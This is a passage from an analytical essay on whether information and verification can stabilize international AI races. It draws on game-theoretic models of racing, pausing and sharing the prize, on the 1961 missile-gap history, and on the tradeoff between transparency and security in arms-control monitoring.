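Trade is one reason states might settle rather than fight. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* models a choice between a war, after which the winner no longer needs to arm, and a peaceful settlement, which avoids destruction and allows trade. In the earlier example of two states disputing 100 a year, war raised the expected value of each later year from 30 to 50, because each state had an even chance of collecting the full 100. If peaceful trade were worth at least 20 a year to each state,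 neither would gain from war, however patient it was. But advanced AI could weaken this incentive to settle if it allowed the winner to make for itself what it used to buy from its rival.

The model by Roussel and colleagues expresses the harm from losing control of superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Suppose two evenly matched states are fairly sure that superintelligence is achievable. If the winner takes everything, the model's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once the harm is about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. If the loser gets 30 percent of the winner's payoff after a safe win, that threshold falls to about 0.8. Sharing can therefore make a pause possible when states fear a loss of control half as much, provided the loser actually gets its share.

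### Limits on what a winner could do

Patell and Guest (2026) address the commitment problem more directly in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Their immediate concern is that a frightened rival might start a preventive war.

Public promises are the weakest option. In the model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have little power left to do so. Sacrifices made in advance to show good intentions are no more convincing, because an aggressive government would gladly make them to avoid a preventive war and have the chance to dominate everyone later.

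Collateral gives a leading state more reason to keep its commitments. The United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. In the 100/900 example, a leader that stood to lose collateral worth more than 120 would have reason to give the laggard the promised 300. But an AI boom could make the chips worth little compared with the gains from domination, and a state with overwhelming military power might take them back.

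Another idea is to build weapons that physically cannot strike first. This would remove the option of domination instead of penalizing it, but rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no unrestricted weapons hidden elsewhere and that nobody could trick the restricted ones into detecting a false attack. Collateral and restricted weapons both work mainly through enforcement, but rivals need information to confirm that the enforcement is real. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such measures lie far outside current policy and do not claim that the United States should adopt them.

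Information about American intentions is more likely to help when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use it to dominate them. Suppose a rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it. It then puts the chance of domination at 12.5 percent. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war that was certain to avert it, the rival attacks whenever that chance is above 10 percent. Reassurance that lowers only the last probability, from 50 percent to 30, brings the total down to 7.5 percent and prevents the war. A full-information model assumes this uncertainty away, so a skeptic has to show that the rival would still be afraid once it understood the United States better.

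### Whether restraint pays anyway

If racing were against a state's own interest, the state would not need a binding promise from its rival to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is generally against a state's interest. They list five routes to catastrophe, and aligned AI (AI that does what its owners intend) removes only one of them. The dangers of preventive war and domestic tyranny, which Katzke and Futerman also stress, would remain.

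Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument relies on changing the payoffs, but it depends on enforcement more than it first appears to. After they allow for catastrophe and for doubts about a decisive advantage, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so even a slight doubt about the rival would favour it. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and possibly deterrence would reduce the dangers, which turns the contest into a stag hunt. But a state can expect those extra benefits only if it expects cooperation to hold, and they call for verification and strong enforcement to help ensure that it does. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic.

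Roussel and colleagues show how far fear of the technology could replace trust between states. In their winner-takes-all example with evenly matched states, restraint is one stable outcome when losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Within that range, each state pauses only if it expects the other to, so verification still matters. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races, so neither needs inspections or outside guarantees. The evidence that matters is then about the technology, and how leaders weigh it depends on how bad they think defeat would be.

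A laggard may be harder to persuade to pause than a leader. Suppose the laggard would have only a 12 percent chance of winning if both sides took the same precautions. When losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. The leader's pause could therefore give the laggard a chance to overtake it.

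For these figures, Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control, an estimate they base on surveys of AI researchers. They also assume that states choose once and cannot change their minds, which removes the commitment problem from the model. In a longer contest, they expect states would pause only until the benefit of further safety work fell below the benefit of getting ahead. A pause motivated by fear of the technology would then become harder to sustain as the technology became safer. The laggard would face the same choice as before, unless the rivals had used the pause to find a way to bind the eventual winner.

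## The missile gap: satellites corrected the estimate and the buildup went on

In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than American officials had feared, but it kept building its own for most of the decade. Skeptics cite the episode because much better information did not end the race. How strongly it supports their argument depends on why American leaders wanted the missiles and what they would have done without the new information.

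### How analysts arrived at 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, Bird and Bird describe how little American analysts could find out about what came next. That November the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961.

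The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, which would take about 500 long-range bombers, and they interpreted the evidence from Soviet factories to fit. CIA economists then noticed that the serial numbers on the bombers' tails ended only in 0 to 4, which suggested that the factory was making them in batches of five instead of ten. The bomber estimate collapsed, but the Air Force still assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to launch a surprise attack. According to Kaplan, it kept the figure of 500 and applied it to ICBMs instead of bombers.

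By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers in mid-1961. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists forecasts of 150 from the CIA, 50 from the Army and Navy, and 200 from the Air Force. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had the incentive to exaggerate that Fearon describes. He boasted in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and many Americans believed him.

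President Eisenhower was more skeptical. An aide had reviewed the failed bomber estimates for him, and he had seen photographs from U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. But he kept the flights secret from Congress, so his critics there, who had heard mainly the Air Force's numbers, thought he was complacent.

### What the satellites found

In August 1960, on its fourteenth attempt, the secret satellite programme Corona returned usable film. The first fully successful satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Corona gave the United States a one-sided version of the aerial inspection Eisenhower had offered Moscow in 1955.

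Analysts still needed a year to settle the question, because the pictures were blurry and a missile that did not appear in one might be somewhere else. They had to rule out suspected sites one at a time. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a new National Intelligence Estimate issued on 21 September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The first Soviet missile had proved too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the agencies expected few additions until a better one was ready in late 1962. They thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the upper figure allowed for sites they had missed. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number at about 50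 launchers, which the Army and Navy had forecast a year earlier, when it was the lowest forecast.

In the new estimate, the agencies still counted 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them aimed at Europe, and still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs.

On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made the American advantage public. Time's *Our Real Strength* reports his claim that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he recalled that the administration wanted to deter Moscow in the crisis over Berlin and to get European allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces; neither aim was to reassure the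 Soviet Union.

### Which decisions came before the correction

Much of the American buildup was already under way. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* records that by the time Eisenhower's administration left office, it had set a goal of 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and authorized 19 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. (Minuteman was a small ICBM that could sit in a protected underground silo.) In February 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's new defence secretary, sped up work on Polaris and proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman. By autumn the government had ordered 600 Minuteman missiles and committed to 29 Polaris submarines, each with 16 missiles.

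McNamara proposed a larger missile force at about the same time as the estimate of Soviet strength was corrected. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after 23 September, proposed a force that by mid-1967 would include 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 100 of them mobile, and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. It put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers, somewhat above the new estimate but far below the old forecasts. Kennedy's budget largely followed McNamara's priorities.

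The goal of 1,000 Minuteman missiles was not yet final in November 1963, when officials were still debating whether to set it at 950 or 1,200. They later settled on 1,000, all in silos. Before the debate over the 1963 budget, the United States had committed itself to about 64 percent of the 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris missiles it eventually deployed. The remaining 36 percent is the better test of how leaders responded to the corrected estimate.

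| Year | American ICBMs | American Polaris missiles | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 42 | 80 | 10–25 |
| 1962 | 126 | 96 | a few dozen |
| 1963 | 363 | 144 | 105–120 |
| 1964 | 849 | 288 | about 200 |
| 1965 | 999 | 480 | about 250 |
| 1966 | 1,140 | 560 | about 300 |
| 1967 | 1,231 | 656 | 500–700 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 656 | 800–900 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 656 | just over 1,000 |

The American numbers up to 1967 are McNamara's September 1961 figures for the middle of each year, and those in the last two rows are actual forces. The United States ended up with fewer ICBMs than he planned because it retired most of its older Atlas and Titan missiles, of which he had expected to keep 231. The Soviet figures for 1961 and 1963 are American intelligence estimates, and the 1963 estimate is from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The other Soviet figures are rounded because published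 counts differ, especially for 1967.

### Why Washington kept building

The corrected estimate was about Soviet ICBMs, but the American force had many other targets. McNamara's planners expected 1,200 to 1,700 targets in the Soviet Union by 1965. About 800 were cities, bomber bases, other airfields, air defences, nuclear stores and naval bases, which would have been on the list even if the Soviet Union had no ICBMs. Most of the others were missile sites that the planners expected the Soviets to build over the next few years.

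McNamara also rejected minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to retaliate against cities, because it would leave the United States unable to limit the damage if war broke out and would weaken its promise to defend its allies. He wanted a larger force that could destroy the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union had held back from its first attack. But he opposed a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union by striking first. He thought the Soviets could cheaply counter such a force, and would probably find it so threatening that building it risked provoking an arms race.

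Uncertainty about future Soviet forces was another reason to build. In a February 1961 budget review, published by the State Department, McNamara called for an "insurance philosophy" of paying for options that the country might never use. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972) recounts that even after estimates fell during 1960, the new administration could not rule out that a substantial Soviet buildup was already in progress. The satellites removed much of that doubt, but they could not settle McNamara's doubt about the mid-1960s, because Soviet leaders might not yet have decided what to build and American choices would influence their decision. The intelligence agencies also thought there was a good chance that Moscow had not decided. This is an example of Rosato's argument about future intentions.

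These considerations justified a large force, but not necessarily one as large as McNamara proposed. In November 1961 Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded what military reasons alone could justify. McNamara's own analysis suggested that a smaller force would be enough, especially given the latest intelligence. The advisers asked, for example, why the United States needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 cities when the 29 already planned would threaten about 150. Kennedy's aide Carl Kaysen and the Bureau of the Budget pressed unsuccessfully for cuts.

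Politics probably explains part of the difference. Gilpatric recalled in the 1986 interview that the Air Force had first asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles and then for 2,000. It had also arranged for many congressional staff members to belong to its reserve. When Arthur Goldberg, the labour secretary, visited missile sites to settle strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to take their case directly to Kennedy. Kennedy ignored the advice, but his advisers knew that even McNamara's plan could look weak to a public that expected the missile force to keep growing.

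The military chiefs also wanted to keep the Soviet Union behind, so learning that it was behind gave them no reason to stop the buildup. In November 1962, they told McNamara in a memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* that the United States needed a "clear margin of superiority" and the ability to strike first and come out ahead. If the whole government had shared that goal, and Moscow had insisted on at least parity, the race would have been close to a deadlock.

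By 1963 some officials also valued the buildup as a bargaining tool. Kaysen seemed to think that 950 Minuteman missiles could do almost the same job as 1,200. But Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, argued against easing the pressure without a political agreement. He worried that if the United States cut back on its own, the Soviet Union would get what it wanted and remain free to change course later. A more accurate count of Soviet launchers would not have solved this commitment problem.

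### Did publishing the truth speed up the Soviet buildup?

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, and he learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans knew too. In a letter from Columbia University, held by the National Library of Medicine, a writer who uses "we" for the American side recalls that Washington also briefed NATO governments in detail, including some it knew Soviet agents had penetrated. Once the bluff had failed, Soviet leaders who wanted the influence that came with a large missile force had to build one or find a substitute.

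There is little sign that Gilpatric's speech made the Soviets build faster over the next two years. A month before the speech, American analysts had forecast 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and in October 1963 they counted 105 to 120. The new missiles had been in development since about 1958. Analysts expected a launch site to take at least a year and a half to complete, so a decision in late 1961 to build faster would have had little effect on the count before 1963.

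The speech may have mattered indirectly through Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, and one common explanation for placing some in Cuba in 1962 is that it wanted a quick way to make up for its shortage of ICBMs. Kennedy forced Khrushchev to withdraw them, which gave Soviet leaders another reason to want a larger force at home.

The large Soviet expansion came in the second half of the 1960s. *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980) connects the drive for parity with the Communist Party congress of 1966. By then Soviet leaders had been through the Cuban crisis and seen the United States add hundreds of missiles a year. Either would have given them a motive to catch up even if Gilpatric had never spoken. His speech may have made the need feel more urgent, but the American advantage he described was real, and they would have faced it anyway.

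Satellites did not help the Americans predict this expansion. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts now underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. They could count silos far better than before, but they still had to guess how many the Soviet Union would decide to build.

### What the better estimates may have prevented

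The American buildup could have been much larger. The Air Force and Navy proposals would have produced 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by mid-1967, but the United States stopped at 1,710.

McNamara's main argument against the larger force the services wanted did not depend on the satellites. He calculated that either the larger force or the smaller one would destroy about 80 percent of Soviet urban industry in 1965 under mid-range assumptions. The larger force would do better against some military targets, especially unprotected missile sites, but it would cost roughly $10 billion more over five years, and he judged the gain too small. He also pointed out that even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true, the two countries would each have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964.

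Still, the corrected estimate must have made that argument easier to win. In 1960 the CIA had forecast 400 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963, and the Air Force had forecast 700. If those numbers had still been official in late 1961, McNamara probably could not have persuaded Kennedy and Congress to order only 100 more silo-based Minuteman missiles in the 1963 budget when the Air Force wanted 600. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and would have had little room to refuse the Air Force. Any estimate of how much the correction helped McNamara is a guess.

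There is more direct evidence that monitoring led McNamara to wait. He told Kennedy he was confident the United States would discover an unexpectedly large Soviet programme in time to respond. He therefore recommended expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, without ordering all the missiles the Air Force wanted. If the Soviet threat grew, new missiles could be ready in about 26 months. This is the kind of warning Jervis had in mind. It was useful because launch sites were large and slow to build, and because the United States already had enough protected weapons to survive a surprise.

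The case is a weaker test of verification than skeptics sometimes suggest. In 1961 the United States used its satellites to decide unilaterally what to build. There was no treaty limiting missiles for it to verify, and its discovery gave Moscow no assurance that American production would stop. The episode therefore shows that correcting an overestimate of a rival's strength may not be enough to stop a state from arming, but not what would have happened if both governments had received the same facts along with an offer of mutual limits.

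In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers to 1,710 and 2,359 respectively (NATO, 1973), ceilings that satellites could check. The American ceiling equaled the number of launchers the United States had deployed by 1967. Satellites had been photographing launch sites for more than a decade before the agreement, so the ability to count missiles may have been necessary for it but had not been enough to produce it.

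## When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

The satellite photographs of 1961 did not stop the American missile buildup, but there is little sign that they made it more dangerous. In some models of AI races, however, two rivals may both take bigger risks once each learns exactly how capable the other is. The danger is usually that each side skimps on safety to finish first, and the resulting system accidentally harms everyone.

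### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

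A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. (The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.)

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − Δ to the laggard. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. The laggard has no reason to overtake if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

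**s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e**

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. The laggard could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. With enmity still at 0.4, a lead of 0.4 would remove the risk, and a tie would make disaster certain.

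### What the teams know

To compare different amounts of information, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is 2, the gap between the best possible team and the worst is twice what any team can gain by abandoning all its precautions. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
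|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is never the riskiest condition. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time anyway, so it has a lot to lose by building an unsafe system. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies that can compare their models' test scores are no longer in that position.

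Comparing the last two columns is more useful because it shows what happens when secretive rivals reveal their capabilities to each other. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. When capabilities are secret, the stronger team feels confident enough to take every precaution, and the risk is zero. If both teams learn that the lead is only 0.1, safety drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

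Now suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. When capabilities are secret, the stronger team worries that its rival may be ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. Once both teams know the lead is 0.6, the weaker team gives up and the risk falls to zero. Disclosure therefore raises the risk when it reveals a close race and lowers it when it reveals a large lead.

Lower enmity improves safety more when capabilities are public. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum, when both teams' capabilities are public, but raises it by only a third when each team knows only its own. This is why full information is safer in the third row. In the fourth row, where µ is larger, full information is riskier again. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes big risks, but it can win only if its rival is also weak, which becomes much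 less likely as µ grows. Under full information, the risk comes from teams being close in capability, which can still happen however strong they are.

### How much a small lead is worth

The team with the higher score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but a lead in performance now only improves its chance of winning:

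**chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, openness becomes the riskier option when m, which measures decisiveness, reaches about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. In less decisive races openness is safer, because luck weakens close rivals' temptation to cut corners. When two states are level, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points if m is 10, but by only 0.5 points if m is 2.

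A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. If AI follows this pattern, openness will help early on and become dangerous near the end. The AI race may already be fairly decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that the most effective way to improve AI is to train large models with more computing power and data. If he is right, states can predict the results of additional spending better than the early bomb designers could.

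The historical evidence is thinner than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the launch of Sputnik, which showed the United States that it was in a close race and led President Eisenhower to give higher priority to a satellite programme he had been content to run slowly. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had, but the United States kept building missiles after its own satellites had revealed this.

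### The laggard near the finish

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner uses its AI, so a losing team does no damage. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead models two states, either of which can deploy AGI at any time, whether or not it is safe. A disaster harms both states equally, whoever causes it. Tan argues that the size of this harm does not affect the decision to go first, because a state that waits will suffer the same disaster if its rival's system fails.

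Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each state 100, and the loser gets nothing. A state with no rival would deploy only if a safe AGI was worth at least 37.5, because 80 percent of that covers the deployment cost of 10 and the expected disaster loss of 20. A state that expects its rival to deploy if it does not would deploy even if a safe AGI was worth only 12.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, states deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. If a disaster cost 1,000, the upper limit would rise to 262.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5.

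This reasoning holds only if the rival is ready to deploy at the same time, with the same chance of disaster. If monitoring lets a leader verify that its rival is years away from a working system, the leader can wait until its own is safer. Tan concludes that verification would calm the early part of the race.

Near the end of a race, the same monitoring could cause what Tan calls breakout instability. A laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system because it expects to lose everything otherwise. With worse information, it might have kept testing.

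Tan describes this danger without deriving it, and his formula for rivals with different safety levels suggests that the danger has a limit. Suppose AGI is worth 100, the leader's system is 80 percent safe, and the laggard's rushed system would be 50 percent safe. If a disaster costs 100, the laggard expects to lose 10 by rushing and 20 by waiting, so it rushes. If a disaster costs 200, it expects to lose 60 by rushing and 40 by waiting, so it waits. The cost of disaster matters again because the rushed system is more likely than the leader's to cause one.

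The laggard's choice also depends on what it believes about the leader's precautions. If a disaster means a loss of 200 and the laggard thinks the leader's system is also only 50 percent safe, it expects to lose 100 by waiting and will rush. Evidence that the leader's system is 80 percent safe would persuade it to wait. An inspector who reports that the leader is nearly finished could therefore offset some of the danger by also reporting how well the leader has tested its system.

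Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that work, a larger gap between highly hostile rivals increases the risk. A large lead is therefore reassuring only if the laggard can tolerate losing.

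### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes pairing verification with an agreement to share the benefits of AGI. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 100, promising the loser of the race 10 percent of the prize is enough to stop the rush, because the laggard then expects to lose 15 by rushing and 12 by waiting. The loser needs a larger share if both states are to delay until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly. With the numbers used to illustrate the suicide region, the loser would need 40 percent, and the required share approaches half as the loss from a disaster grows.

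Sharing also helps in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it works like a reduction in enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a pledge by AI companies to donate much of any enormous profit to good causes in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, suppose the winner must give away 80 percent of its profits, and every company regards money going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity then falls to about 0.29, and the risk drops from 80 percent to 32 percent. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to abandon such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

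An agreement to share is harder to enforce after someone has won. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and a state with a decisive advantage would have even less to fear from a court. This is the commitment problem again, and it is worst in the highly decisive races where sharing would do the most good.

### The case for clarity

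Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. States that cannot tell what their rivals have built assume the worst and begin to see waiting as riskier than striking. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. AI progress may be harder to assess than nuclear forces because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters.

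Kreps therefore favours moving quickly and visibly. Governments could follow a rival's progress without seeing its code, through published test results, the amount of computing power it uses and what it discloses about its models. Kreps expects AGI, once it exists, to help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises escalate by mistake.

Kreps worries mainly about wars that start through misjudgment, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about accidents caused by haste. Better information could make such wars less likely but such accidents more likely. The Manhattan Project partly supports each view. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks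 after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The argument for speed is weaker than the argument for clarity. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of ambiguity to shorten. Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is roughly right, hurrying would remove little ambiguity and leave less time for testing. Brundage points out that companies sometimes used to hold new models back for many months before release but now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks. Governments could also get the test results and computing figures Kreps wants without speeding anything up.

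Kreps recognises that transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Kreps hopes states will disclose in small, verifiable steps.

### Capability and compliance

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot agree to slow down, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how recklessly to race. When there is a limit on speed, information can also help enforce it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can choose to advance no faster than safety research does. If each can see the other's progress, the threat of an all-out race can keep both at the safe pace. If firms can hide their internal models for a while, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. When safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development,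 a year of concealment gives the cheating firm a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

How much the speed of detecting cheating matters depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, firms cannot sustain the safe pace however quickly they would detect cheating. If it is high enough, they can sustain that pace even when detection takes a long time. In between, they can sustain it only if they detect cheating soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in evaluators who work inside AI companies and report on unreleased models. These evaluators would reveal capability, the same information that makes teams reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model each firm can compare that information with an agreed pace and punish a breach.

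Faster news about a rival's compliance can also do harm. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that can stop developing for good, where each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware. A shorter delay usually helps. But when each firm has moderate doubts about whether its rival would ever stop, a somewhat shorter delay can make matters worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. A very short delay makes stopping first worthwhile again.

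A confidential auditor like the one Forethought proposes could avoid part of the problem by reporting only whether each state is below an agreed limit. The state that was behind would then not learn that its rival was about to finish. But if both states worked right up to the limit, each could guess that they were nearly level. If the agreement then collapsed, they would be in a near-tie, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A treaty that preserved a clear lead for one state would be safer in that respect, but the other state would have less reason to sign it.

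## What monitoring reveals besides compliance

To confirm that a state is keeping an agreement, an inspector has to see a good deal that the agreement does not cover, including things a rival could use against that state. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and where it is weak. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

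Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for why states keep racing. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. If states still refuse inspections, they must have some other reason.

### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm, and the other can monitor it and respond to a threat by arming or attacking. Arming and fighting both waste resources, so some agreement would always leave both states better off. For the agreement to last, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the monitored state prefers to comply. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state prefers keeping the agreement to exploiting what it has learned.

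A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both conditions can fail. Two states share 100 if they keep an agreement, while an open arms race leaves each with 30. The inspected state gets 80 if it arms in secret and its rival doesn't catch it. If its rival does catch it, the race begins and the inspected state gets 30.

| Access for inspectors | Chance of catching cheating | Inspected state's expected payoff from cheating | Inspecting state's payoff from exploiting what it learns |
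|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 75 | 30 |
| Declared sites | 40% | 60 | 45 |
| Most military sites | 50% | 55 | 55 |
| Anywhere, any time | 90% | 35 | 75 |

Suppose the agreement gives each state 50. If inspectors can visit only declared sites, the inspected state will cheat. If they can visit most military sites, both states will break the agreement. If they can go anywhere, the inspected state will comply, but its rival will attack or out-arm it. A different split does not help, because in every row the two states' alternatives to the agreement add up to more than 100.

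If inspections revealed only cheating, the last column would stay at 30. Visits to declared sites would then be enough, even though inspectors would miss cheating more often than they caught it. A split of 65 for the inspected state and 35 for its rival would satisfy both states.

Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, a deal is always possible when there is no trade-off, and that monitoring never has to be perfect. This is true even if the inspected state could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, the rival would be no worse off than if the inspected state had armed without an agreement.

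Under their theory, monitoring that was both sufficient and safe would still offer a way out of an arms race, and neither state would have to trust the other's intentions. Another commitment problem prevents this, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore the weaknesses it discovers.

### Battleships but not bombers

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". A country might conceal a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter.

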